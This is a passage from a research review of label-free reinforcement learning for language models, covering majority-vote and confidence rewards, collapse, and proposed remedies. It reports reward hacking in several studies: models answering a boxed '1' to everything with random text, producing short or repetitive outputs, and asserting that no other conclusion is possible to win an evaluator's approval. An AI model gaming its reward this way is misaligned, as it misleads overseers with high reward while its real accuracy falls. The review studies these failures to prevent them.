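Training on questions where a model's samples disagree could make it drift towards giving the same answer to every question. Suppose eight samples for a hard problem give seven different answers, and only "1" appears twice. "1" wins the vote, and GRPO gives each of those two samples an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update strengthens whatever produced the two winning samples, which might be a method suited to the problem or a general tendency to answer "1". Small whole numbers are common answers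 in mathematics, so "1" could win other scattered votes too, and each win would strengthen the tendency. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why hard problems are more dangerous than easy ones.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, which mathematics models usually put in a box. A model could therefore keep its reasoning and change only the last few tokens, or it could stop reasoning. Either way, the model would earn full reward if its boxed answers agreed.

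### From better answers to "1"

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data. For comparison, they also trained the model with true answers.

| Training set | Problems | Accuracy on the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, mostly competition problems | 17,398 | Peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply |
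| MATH | 12,000 | Matched training on true answers, but fell when training went beyond two passes |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched training on true answers over ten passes |

Accuracy peaked at about double the untrained model's on all three sets. On DAPO, this peak was about 75% of the accuracy that a model trained on true answers eventually reached. That model was still improving when the one trained on majority answers declined.

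Each step used 16 problems, so the DAPO peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, at most a little over half of the collection. The decline therefore began before the model had seen every problem once, so repeating problems can't have caused it.

When accuracy fell, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. A developer without an answer key might have mistaken the almost perfect reward for success. The jump in KL divergence was a better warning, and it can also be measured without an answer key. Training already penalized moving away from the original model, but the penalty was too small to prevent the drop in accuracy.

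After 1,200 training steps, the model gave a boxed 1 as its answer to every problem. One problem was to count the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5 (there are eight). Before training, the model started a sensible count but ran out of space. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Other responses surrounded the 1 with different fragments of text and code.

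Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the answer as essentially random. The wording had become more varied while the answers had become identical, so a developer monitoring only the text's variety would have missed the problem. They saw the same fall on DAPO with Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model with twice as many parameters, so neither the first model's small size nor its specialised mathematical training was the sole cause.

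### Why a small set of questions is safer

Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems, as in TTRL. Accuracy rose, levelled off quickly and did not fall. However, they found that the model gave a single response to nearly every problem. This presumably means that it repeated one answer in every sample for a given problem, because giving the same answer to all 30 problems could not have kept accuracy high.

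The outputs had therefore collapsed, with nearly every sample for a problem giving the same answer, but accuracy had not collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that the model soon settled on an answer to each of the 30 problems, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. Their algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward, so the result is zero when all the samples agree, as in GRPO. A large collection of problems keeps supplying new ones on which the samples disagree, so the updates continue, and a habit that produces agreement on any problem becomes more and more useful for earning reward.

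He et al. tested the effect of training set size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so only the number of different problems changed. With 32 or 128 problems, performance stayed stable. With 512 or more, the majority reward rose while the rewards became less accurate. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of those with 512 did.

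The model went through each problem 600 times in the smallest run, but saw most of them only once in the largest. Heavy repetition was therefore safer than variety, the opposite of what one would expect from ordinary overfitting. Even training on the 32 problems with wrong majority answers, from the experiment described earlier, did not lower accuracy on other tests.

He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while a large set changes it everywhere. They report that the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But they measured it on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model had changed on others. The lower divergence with 32 problems could also have a simpler explanation, because the model soon gave unanimous answers to them and many of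 the 600 steps probably changed it very little.

The boundary between 128 and 512 problems is not a general rule, since accuracy rose substantially when Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 problems of MATH-500. But they made only ten passes through the problems, compared with about 37 for He's set of 512, and MATH-500 is easier than DAPO for most models. Shafayat and colleagues also saw accuracy fall earlier on DAPO than on MATH. They infer that training on hard problems is more likely to push a model away from what it learned in pretraining, because agreement is then much easier to achieve than correctness.

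He and colleagues also trained for one pass on each of four collections of 8,000 to 56,000 problems. The two largest led to clear reward hacking and the two smallest did not. This difference may be due to training length rather than collection size. At their usual 64 problems per step, one pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest collection and 875 on the largest, so the runs on the smaller collections may have ended before the decline.

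### Five rewards and their failures

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model without an answer key. He et al. compared it with four rewards based on the model's own confidence, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the full DAPO dataset. Accuracy followed roughly the same pattern under all five rewards, rising and then falling, but the outputs failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
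|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

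The probability of a text shrinks with every added token, so short answers get a higher reward. The two entropy rewards average over the text instead. Predictable tokens raise that average, so a model can increase its reward by repeating itself.

Majority voting avoids both problems because it ignores the wording and counts only final answers. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly contrast rewards for confidence, which can lead to repetitive strings, with rewards for agreement, which can lead to an answer that is consistent but wrong. The wrong answer may be harder to notice than the repetition, because a fluent solution with a wrong answer looks much like a correct one.

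He and colleagues then varied the settings for majority voting, one at a time:

- **Number of samples.** With 32 samples per problem, the run collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through DAPO.
- **Temperature.** Sampling at 0.6 or 0.8 made the labels unstable. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak, and 1.0 gave the best balance.
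- **Mini-batch size.** The program can make one update from all 64 problems in a step or divide them into smaller groups and update after each. With groups of one problem, training collapsed within 20 steps. By the later updates the model has changed, but the program is still using samples and votes from the older version.
- **KL penalty.** Adding one delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

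The model collapsed sooner when its labels came from a vote among 32 samples than from a vote among eight, even though the larger vote identifies the population majority more reliably. He et al. attribute this to a stronger push towards the majority answer. Chance may also have delayed collapse in the runs with few samples, because the winner of a close vote changes more often in a small sample, so training doesn't reinforce the same answer every time.

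When the researchers combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation and that better settings can only postpone it. Their evidence is good for majority voting on this model, but it doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable for every reward. Training on self-certainty remained stable in some settings, although accuracy then hardly improved. All of these tuning experiments used the same 1.7-billion-parameter model.

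Training that stops in time can help with tasks other than mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with majority rewards. Its score on a programming test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, rose from 52.9% to 56.9%. Training with rewards based on the true answers led to almost the same scores, 30.5% and 57.1%.

### The effect of the starting model

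He et al. also trained different models on DAPO with majority rewards and measured reward accuracy. Lucky hits, in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from a wrong majority answer, can inflate this measure. They disappear once a model collapses, because if all the samples for a question agree, they all earn 1, and those rewards are either all right or all wrong.

| Model | Earlier training | Result |
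|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Also fine-tuned on reasoning | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Also fine-tuned on instructions | Improved at first, then failed |

Fine-tuning delayed the failure in both families, but the kind of fine-tuning mattered. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the base and general instruction-tuned versions reached complete agreement by about step 180, while the mathematics version and the DeepSeek model did not. All the Llama models eventually failed, with the instruction-tuned one lasting longest.

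In two comparisons, the smaller model remained stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for much longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training remained stable about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to errors in the rewards. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer can't assume a larger model will be safer.

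He et al. measured these differences with the Model Collapse Step, the first training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, meaning that almost every reward is wrong. A model that takes longer to reach that point presumably starts out with confidence that better predicts correctness. They wanted to know whether the measurement could identify models that would learn well from true answers, since developers otherwise find this out only through expensive training.

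They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained on DAPO with true answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy in one attempt with its chance of finding the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. To shorten the test, they used the smallest mini-batches, which cause an early collapse. By their estimate, testing all seven models this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

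With those settings, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The result may therefore depend mainly on the difference between a weak group and a strong group, and may be less useful for choosing between two good models.

He and colleagues also say that the measurement needs no true answers, but their definition uses reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without an answer key for the training problems. A developer without an answer key could record when the samples become unanimous, but unanimity can also mean that the model has found the right answers.

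### Following individual problems

Average accuracy can hide large changes on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan ran TTRL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. They sorted the problems by how often the samples were correct near the start and at the end of training.

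For three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, they report that 44.5% of the problems were stable and right, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% were degraded. Lin and colleagues describe the degraded problems as having gone from correct to incorrect and point out that there were 31 times as many of them as learned ones. Their definitions are less clear-cut:

| Category | Correct samples at the start | Correct samples at the end |
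|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower than at the start |
| Marginal, degraded | 15% to under 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal, stable | 15% to under 70% | Anything from 15 points lower to 100% |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

A problem that falls from 95% to 70% correct counts as "degraded" even though its majority answer is still right. It also counts as "stable and right", although the categories are supposed to be separate. A problem that rises from 20% to 100% correct counts as "marginal and stable" instead of "learned". The 31-to-1 ratio therefore compares a broad category of losses with a narrow category of gains.

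Most of the degraded problems also come from one run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Training degraded 53.8% of the problems in that run, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. By these percentages, the Llama run accounts for about 270 of the roughly 340 degraded cases behind the combined figure.

In that Llama run, however, the share of correct samples on degraded problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, so most of the declines can't have been as mild as a drop from 95% to 70%.

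### How the average can rise anyway

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at some problems, as long as the gains on other problems are larger. Suppose a test has ten problems. On six of them, the share of correct samples rises from 60% to 90%. On two others, it falls from 80% to 30%, and the model never solves the remaining two. The average rises by 8 points. By Lin's definitions, two problems were degraded and none were learned, because the six that improved all started above 15%.

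Lin and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, suggesting that more consistent answers to problems the model could already solve hide the damage. But their figures for MATH-500 don't support this. In the two models they give details for, average accuracy fell slightly on problems classed as stable and right, and very few problems were in the marginal and stable group. Taken together, the changes in all the categories imply that average accuracy fell by about 36 points for Llama and 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yet their main results show increases, from 43.9% to 52.1% for Llama and from 77.2% to 81.0% for Qwen.

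The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same model at the same point in training. The main results may come from an earlier point, before accuracy fell, while the categories describe the end of the run. That would match the rise and fall in the other experiments, but then the average measured at the end of the run would also show the damage.

The training settings may also have made the damage worse. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes through MATH-500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues, and used the small mini-batches that He and colleagues found to speed up collapse. Llama did much better on smaller sets, with 12.0% of problems degraded on AMC and 3.3% on AIME 2024. Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to difficulty. They argue that damage is greatest between two extremes, because a weak model has few correct answers to lose on the hardest tests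 and a strong model has secure majorities on easy ones. But the MATH-500 run also had about six times as many steps as the AMC run, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

### The disappearance of correct minority answers

When a problem's label becomes wrong, the model usually still gives the correct answer in a minority of its samples for a while, but each update makes that answer rarer. Eventually, hardly any of the 64 samples contain it, and it has almost no chance of winning a later vote. After that, only training on other problems could bring it back.

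Lin and colleagues call the period before this happens the correct-answer extinction window. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received almost 58% of the votes at the start of training and nearly none in the final third. Degraded problems rarely recovered. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed earlier on the AIME sets.

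To detect the window without an answer key, they measure the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rose early in training, while different answers were competing for the majority, then fell as the majority answers became fixed. Accuracy began to fall visibly only after that. In the Llama run on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped.

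A falling flip rate therefore gives a developer some warning that the labels are about to become permanent. It doesn't show whether they are right, because the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers. Qwen3-4B started with secure majorities on most of MATH-500, and the labels it settled on were mostly correct. By the time Llama's labels became fixed, the model had stopped producing correct answers that it could produce earlier.

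## Which changes make the training safer, and what can they not repair?

Several changes to majority-vote training delay or prevent collapse, and some also raise accuracy. They give less weight to doubtful votes, take votes from a different source, or reward the model for keeping its solutions varied. None of them can detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the model, although in one experiment a very small amount of such evidence was enough to prevent collapse.

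### Learning less from doubtful votes

Because close votes give unstable labels, Wang and colleagues designed a method that learns less from them. Like Prasad's group, they train on pairs of solutions, but they draw new samples in every round. Each pair has one solution that reached the pseudo-label and one that did not. For a question $x$ with $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\beta_x\log\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}\right],\qquad \beta_x=\beta_{\text{base}}\,\kappa(x)$$

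where $\kappa(x)$ is the vote share and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is a constant. The number $\nu_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the model has moved towards the winning solution in pair $i$ since the round began. One half means no change. A low vote share makes the exponent large, so the loss depends mostly on pairs where $\nu_i$ is already high. The model has little left to learn from those pairs, which keeps the update small.

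Suppose $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is 1 and a question has two pairs, with $\nu$ values of 0.8 and 0.4. When the vote share falls from 75% to 25%, the first pair's portion of the weight rises from 72% to 94%, and the factor that limits the size of the update falls from 0.31 to 0.22.

At the start of a round, however, every $\nu_i$ is exactly one half, so all pairs have equal weight whatever the vote share. The vote share can matter only if the program makes more than one update from the same samples.

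The method also stores a question's solutions once all its samples give the same answer. If a later vote favours a different answer, it discards the new pairs and fine-tunes the model on the stored solutions, whether or not their answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of those 24, all four methods collapsed. The biggest improvements came where TTRL had made the model worse. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 45.3% after training with their method, compared with 10.9% after TTRL and 39.5% before training. On the four competition benchmarks, their method scored between 4.1 points below TTRL and 4.7 points above it.

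*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes TTRL-Guard, which looks at how a problem's label has changed over time as well as at the current vote. For each problem, it tracks the flip rate, here the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed. It then makes three changes to TTRL:

- It gives a problem less weight while its label keeps changing. (The paper's abstract describes lowering the weight as the flip rate declines, but the main formula lowers it when the flip rate is high.) The weight has to multiply the problem's loss. If it multiplied only the rewards, it would have no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation and the weight would cancel.
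- While the flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. With 64 samples, a wrong runner-up with 16 votes earns this reward, and a correct answer with 15 does not.
- It skips some updates on problems whose label used to change often and now has strong agreement. The paper treats this pattern as a sign that a wrong answer has taken over, but a right answer that wins a contested vote produces the same pattern.

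Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was higher than with TTRL for all three models: 29.2% instead of 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 45.5% instead of 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 59.7% instead of 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. About two thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5 came from AIME 2025, where accuracy was 24.1% instead of 15.6%. That difference is about ten correct samples out of 120, with four samples for each of 30 problems.

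For Llama, Lin and colleagues report that the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, although elsewhere they give 53.8% for plain TTRL on MATH-500. The problems that still degraded lost 75 points on average, up from 63. Lin and colleagues also say TTRL-Guard works best when a model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy, and that settings chosen for one dataset may do harm on another. A developer without an answer key can't measure accuracy to choose those settings.

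The model's confidence may also help when the vote is doubtful. *Beyond Majority Voting* weights each vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of its reasoning, so two high-confidence votes can outweigh three low-confidence ones. It also divides the samples into subgroups, each with its own label. With this method, called SCOPE, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2% with TTRL. In Lin's tests, SCOPE helped Llama and Qwen3-4B, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.0%, slightly lower than with TTRL.

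### Taking the votes from somewhere else

In ordinary majority-vote training, the same samples determine the label and are rewarded for matching it. Zhang and colleagues separate these two roles in Co-rewarding, which has two main versions.

The first version uses two wordings of each question. The majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. Suppose most samples for the restaurant bill leave out the appetizer and reach \$96, but most samples for a clearer wording reach \$108. The label for the original question is then \$108, so the minority of its samples that got the correct answer earn the reward. If most samples leave out the appetizer under both wordings, both labels are \$96. Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any of the models being trained, wrote the new wordings, so the method had some outside help.

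The second version gets its labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, the program updates the teacher's parameters:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha\cdot\text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{model}$$

During training, $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so each step replaces 1% of the teacher at first and only 0.01% by the end. If the model starts answering "1" to every question, the teacher's votes don't immediately change to match.

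The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, same wording | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Current model, other wording | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Teacher that never changes | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
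| Slowly changing teacher, other wording | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| Answer key | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Rewording the questions kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. The slowly changing teacher kept training stable on both. Training with the answer key still gave clearly better results on every test except GSM8K.

A fixed teacher, whose labels always come from the untrained model, provides a comparison missing from the original TTRL experiments. On AIME 2024, its labels led to a better result than labels from the current model. Updating the labels during training can correct mistakes but also introduce new ones, and here the harm seems to have been at least as large as the benefit.

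Much of the benefit of rewording may come from having more varied questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on both wordings of the MATH questions but let each wording keep its own label, the model scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and 93.5% on GSM8K. Swapping the labels raised the scores only to 81.2% and 93.7%.

Other groups got worse results from the rewording version in test-time training. Wang and colleagues found that it beat TTRL in only two of 30 combinations. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports an average of 52.5% for it on Qwen3-8B, compared with 58.2% for TTRL. Both groups were comparing it with their own methods. Test-time training also usually involves small sets of questions, where collapse is less common, so a method designed to prevent collapse is less useful there.

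### Rewarding different solutions

Training on agreement can raise the accuracy of a single sample while lowering pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, when $k$ is large. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this drop by rewarding novel reasoning.

Their method, EVOL-RL, still takes a majority vote. A program then converts each solution into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar lists, and gives the solution a novelty score:

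$$u_i = 1-\left(\tfrac12\,\bar s_i+\tfrac12\,m_i\right)$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the solution's average similarity to others on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other solution on either side. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 on each side, then maps them to between 0.5 and 1 for solutions with the majority answer and between −1 and −0.5 for the others. A response without a usable answer gets −1.

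In the restaurant example, samples 1 and 7 both calculate 90 × 1.2, so their rewards would be near the bottom of the majority range. Sample 5, which adds the tip to each part of the bill, would get more. But if \$96 had won the vote, every correct solution would get at most −0.5, less than any solution that reached \$96 would get.

To keep the output varied, EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for uncertainty about the next token and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit so that rare solutions can gain probability faster. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems without their answers. AIME 2025 was not in the training data.

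| | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 17.7 | 35.6 | 15.9 | 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL without the uncertainty bonus | 10.0 | 31.4 | 6.6 | 27.8 |

TTRL's two scores on AIME 2024 are identical, so the trained model solved five problems on every attempt and none of the other 25. It no longer solved some problems that the untrained model sometimes got right.

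The uncertainty bonus mattered more than the novelty reward in this run. When Zhou and colleagues trained on MATH-500 instead, the novelty reward had the larger effect, and removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. The improvement in single-sample accuracy may depend on the model or settings. *Beyond Majority Voting* found almost no difference between EVOL-RL and TTRL on Qwen3-8B, with both averaging 58.2%.

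### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers usually set the strength of such bonuses by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out how strong the bonuses need to be in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They use "exploration" to mean any part of the reward or loss that keeps a model's probability spread over many answers.

Their simplest case is a single question with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term with strength $c$ pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

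- Below $c = 1/n$, only collapsed states are stable. Almost every run ends with nearly all the probability on the answer that was the most likely at the start.
- Between $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, the result depends on where the model starts.
- Above $n/(4(n-1))$, every run ends with all the answers equally likely.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. In the middle regime, if the leading answer starts with probability $M$ below one half and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires

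$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

This is 0.18 when the leader starts at 20% and 0.27 when it starts at 40%, so collapse is easiest to prevent early. TTRL's majority reward has the same three regimes but different boundaries, so a strength that works for one reward may fail for the other.

The result for the first regime strengthens the theorem by He and colleagues, which assumed that the same answer wins every vote. The initial leader's victory now follows from the model of training rather than being assumed. The third regime avoids collapse only by removing any preference between answers, so it doesn't help someone who wants the model to answer the question.

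A bonus for rare answers can leave one answer ahead without letting it take over. Suppose an answer with $N_a$ of the $G$ votes earns an extra $c_b\log(G/N_a)$. Close to collapse, a typical split vote has $G-1$ samples with the leading answer and one with another:

- Each leading sample earns $1 + c_b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$.
- The other sample earns $c_b\log G$.

The lone sample earns more when $c_b\log(G-1)$ is greater than 1, so the threshold is

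$$c_b = \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the threshold is 0.24 for 64 samples and 0.51 for eight. A bonus above the threshold makes GRPO raise the probability of the rare answer and pull the model back from collapse. This holds if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, a model that has not yet collapsed needs a bonus more than twice as strong.

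Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction on 128 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and groups of eight samples. They used an answer key to choose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked. With a bonus of 0.6, just above the predicted threshold, it had collapsed on at most 2%. The same bonus added after the division did not prevent collapse.

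With the bonus in the right place, pass@32 was 71.0%, compared with 56.1% without it. But pass@1 was 36.5%, compared with 48.1% for plain TTRL and 35.4% before training. The bonus kept correct answers among the 32 samples more often, but it removed almost all of the improvement in single-sample accuracy.

Those answers are useful if something can identify them. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model, trained to judge reasoning, to choose the best of 32 solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct 52.6% of the time after training without the bonus, 56.9% after training with it, and 60.3% when the solutions came from the untrained model. A developer with such a judge would therefore have done better on these problems without either kind of training.

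### A confident wrong answer

Hwang and Hwang prove that when a model trains on one question in isolation, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. Such exploration can keep the correct answer at 20% instead of letting it disappear, but can't raise it above a wrong answer at 30%. Training on other questions can change the ranking, as it sometimes does in TTRL, but the change isn't guaranteed to be an improvement.

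The other remedies have a similar limit. Votes alone can't distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident right one, and these remedies add only more evidence from model outputs, such as how often a label has changed or whether a reworded question gets the same answer. If the model makes the same mistake consistently enough, all of this evidence looks the same as it would for a correct answer.

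### Evidence from outside the vote

An external tool can catch some mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds one to TTRL. How much this helps depends on what the tool can check. A calculator would catch a solution to the restaurant bill that claims 90 × 1.2 is 118. It would not catch one that leaves out the appetizer and calculates 80 × 1.2 = 96, because the arithmetic is correct.

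He and colleagues distinguish intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own confidence or agreement, from external ones. External rewards can come from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The product doesn't depend on how many samples proposed those factors. He and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that models trained with self-verification keep improving, without the usual later decline.

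Ordinary text can also supply a reward. A program hides the next part of a document, has the model predict it, and compares the prediction with the actual text. This needs no human labels, and the model can't change the text to match its prediction.

A few questions with known answers may be enough to prevent collapse. The best evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, in which Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used an evaluator's judgement instead of votes. After a model wrote a solution, they asked an evaluator whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself, with its current parameters.

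In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to its results when trained on true answers. When they continued the training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and state that no other conclusion was possible, which made the evaluator more likely to approve. Averaging the judgements of four models did not prevent this, because the same tricks worked on most of them.

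Rentschler and Roberts then included the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of questions, and slipped slightly but did not collapse at 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchored the evaluator's standard of correctness. Empty reassurance also stopped earning a reward whenever the included answer showed that the model's answer was wrong, which may have helped.

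This was one model on easy mathematics, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere, and nobody in these studies tested this remedy with majority votes. It could plausibly work there too, because a model that answers "1" to everything would lose rewards on most questions with a known answer. Arazo's group used correctly labelled images in every batch for a similar reason. But a few known answers mainly discourage habits that affect every question. If the model consistently leaves out the appetizer on a question with no known answer, its pseudo-label is still the wrong total, \$96.

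## What does a majority of samples measure on a moral question?

On a moral question, a majority of samples measures which verdict a model gives most often under a particular prompt and temperature. In mathematics, a program can usually tell whether two final answers are the same number. Moral verdicts come with conditions and reasons, so whoever counts the votes has to decide which answers to treat as the same, and that decision can change which verdict is most common.

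### Forced choice, ratings and free text

The simplest way to get a verdict is forced choice, in which the prompt offers a fixed set of options. If five of eight samples label a lie to a dying relative "permissible" and three label it "not permissible", the count is easy. But the format excludes answers such as "it depends on whether she has asked", and researchers tend to discard refusals. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. When a model refused or ignored the format, they asked again, up to ten attempts in all. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so the retries probably changed little in their study. In principle, though, if a model refused half the time and otherwise always answered "permissible", that answer would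 get 100% of the vote.

A rating scale lets a model express degrees of permissibility. Suppose 1 means clearly wrong and 7 means clearly permissible, and the eight samples give 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The most common rating is 3, which is on the "wrong" side of the midpoint, but five of the eight ratings are on the "permissible" side and the average is 4.75. A vote that requires exact matches treats 5 and 6 as no closer than 1 and 7. A developer could instead take the average or count the ratings on each side of the midpoint, but with these samples either method would reverse the result.

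Free text is closest to how people ask for advice, but it is the hardest to count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two people sort 100 free-text responses about everyday disputes, including many ambiguous ones, into five categories of blame. The two agreed 66.1% of the time, and 88.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether the response blamed the person telling the story.

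### Grouping answers by meaning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, automate the grouping in a training method called EMPO. (They are a different team from the one behind Co-rewarding.) It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, 12 in the free-text experiments.
2. The first answer starts a group. A program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the two mean the same, and otherwise starts a new one.
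3. Each answer earns a reward equal to its group's share of the samples.
4. GRPO updates the model.

In the free-text experiments, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model compares the final answers and ignores the reasoning. The prompt tells the model being trained to put its final answer in a box. When Zhang and colleagues used a weaker model for the comparison, they saw frequent reward hacking.

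EMPO also skips some questions, using semantic entropy to decide which:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of samples in group $j$. The entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one group, and it rises as they spread across groups. EMPO trains only on questions whose entropy is between a lower and an upper limit. On moral questions, the upper limit could remove the cases on which the model's answers vary most.

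When the sampled answers fall into only two groups of unequal size, EMPO has the same effect as majority-vote training. If the split is five to three, EMPO's rewards are 0.625 and 0.375 instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO rescales both pairs to the same advantages, +0.77 and −1.29. The methods differ when there are three or more groups, because EMPO gives a common minority answer a higher reward than a rare one.

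On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for training with an answer key. Much of that gain may come from better formatting, since the model reached 46.8% without EMPO when its prompt included five worked examples. The experiments did not include moral dilemmas.

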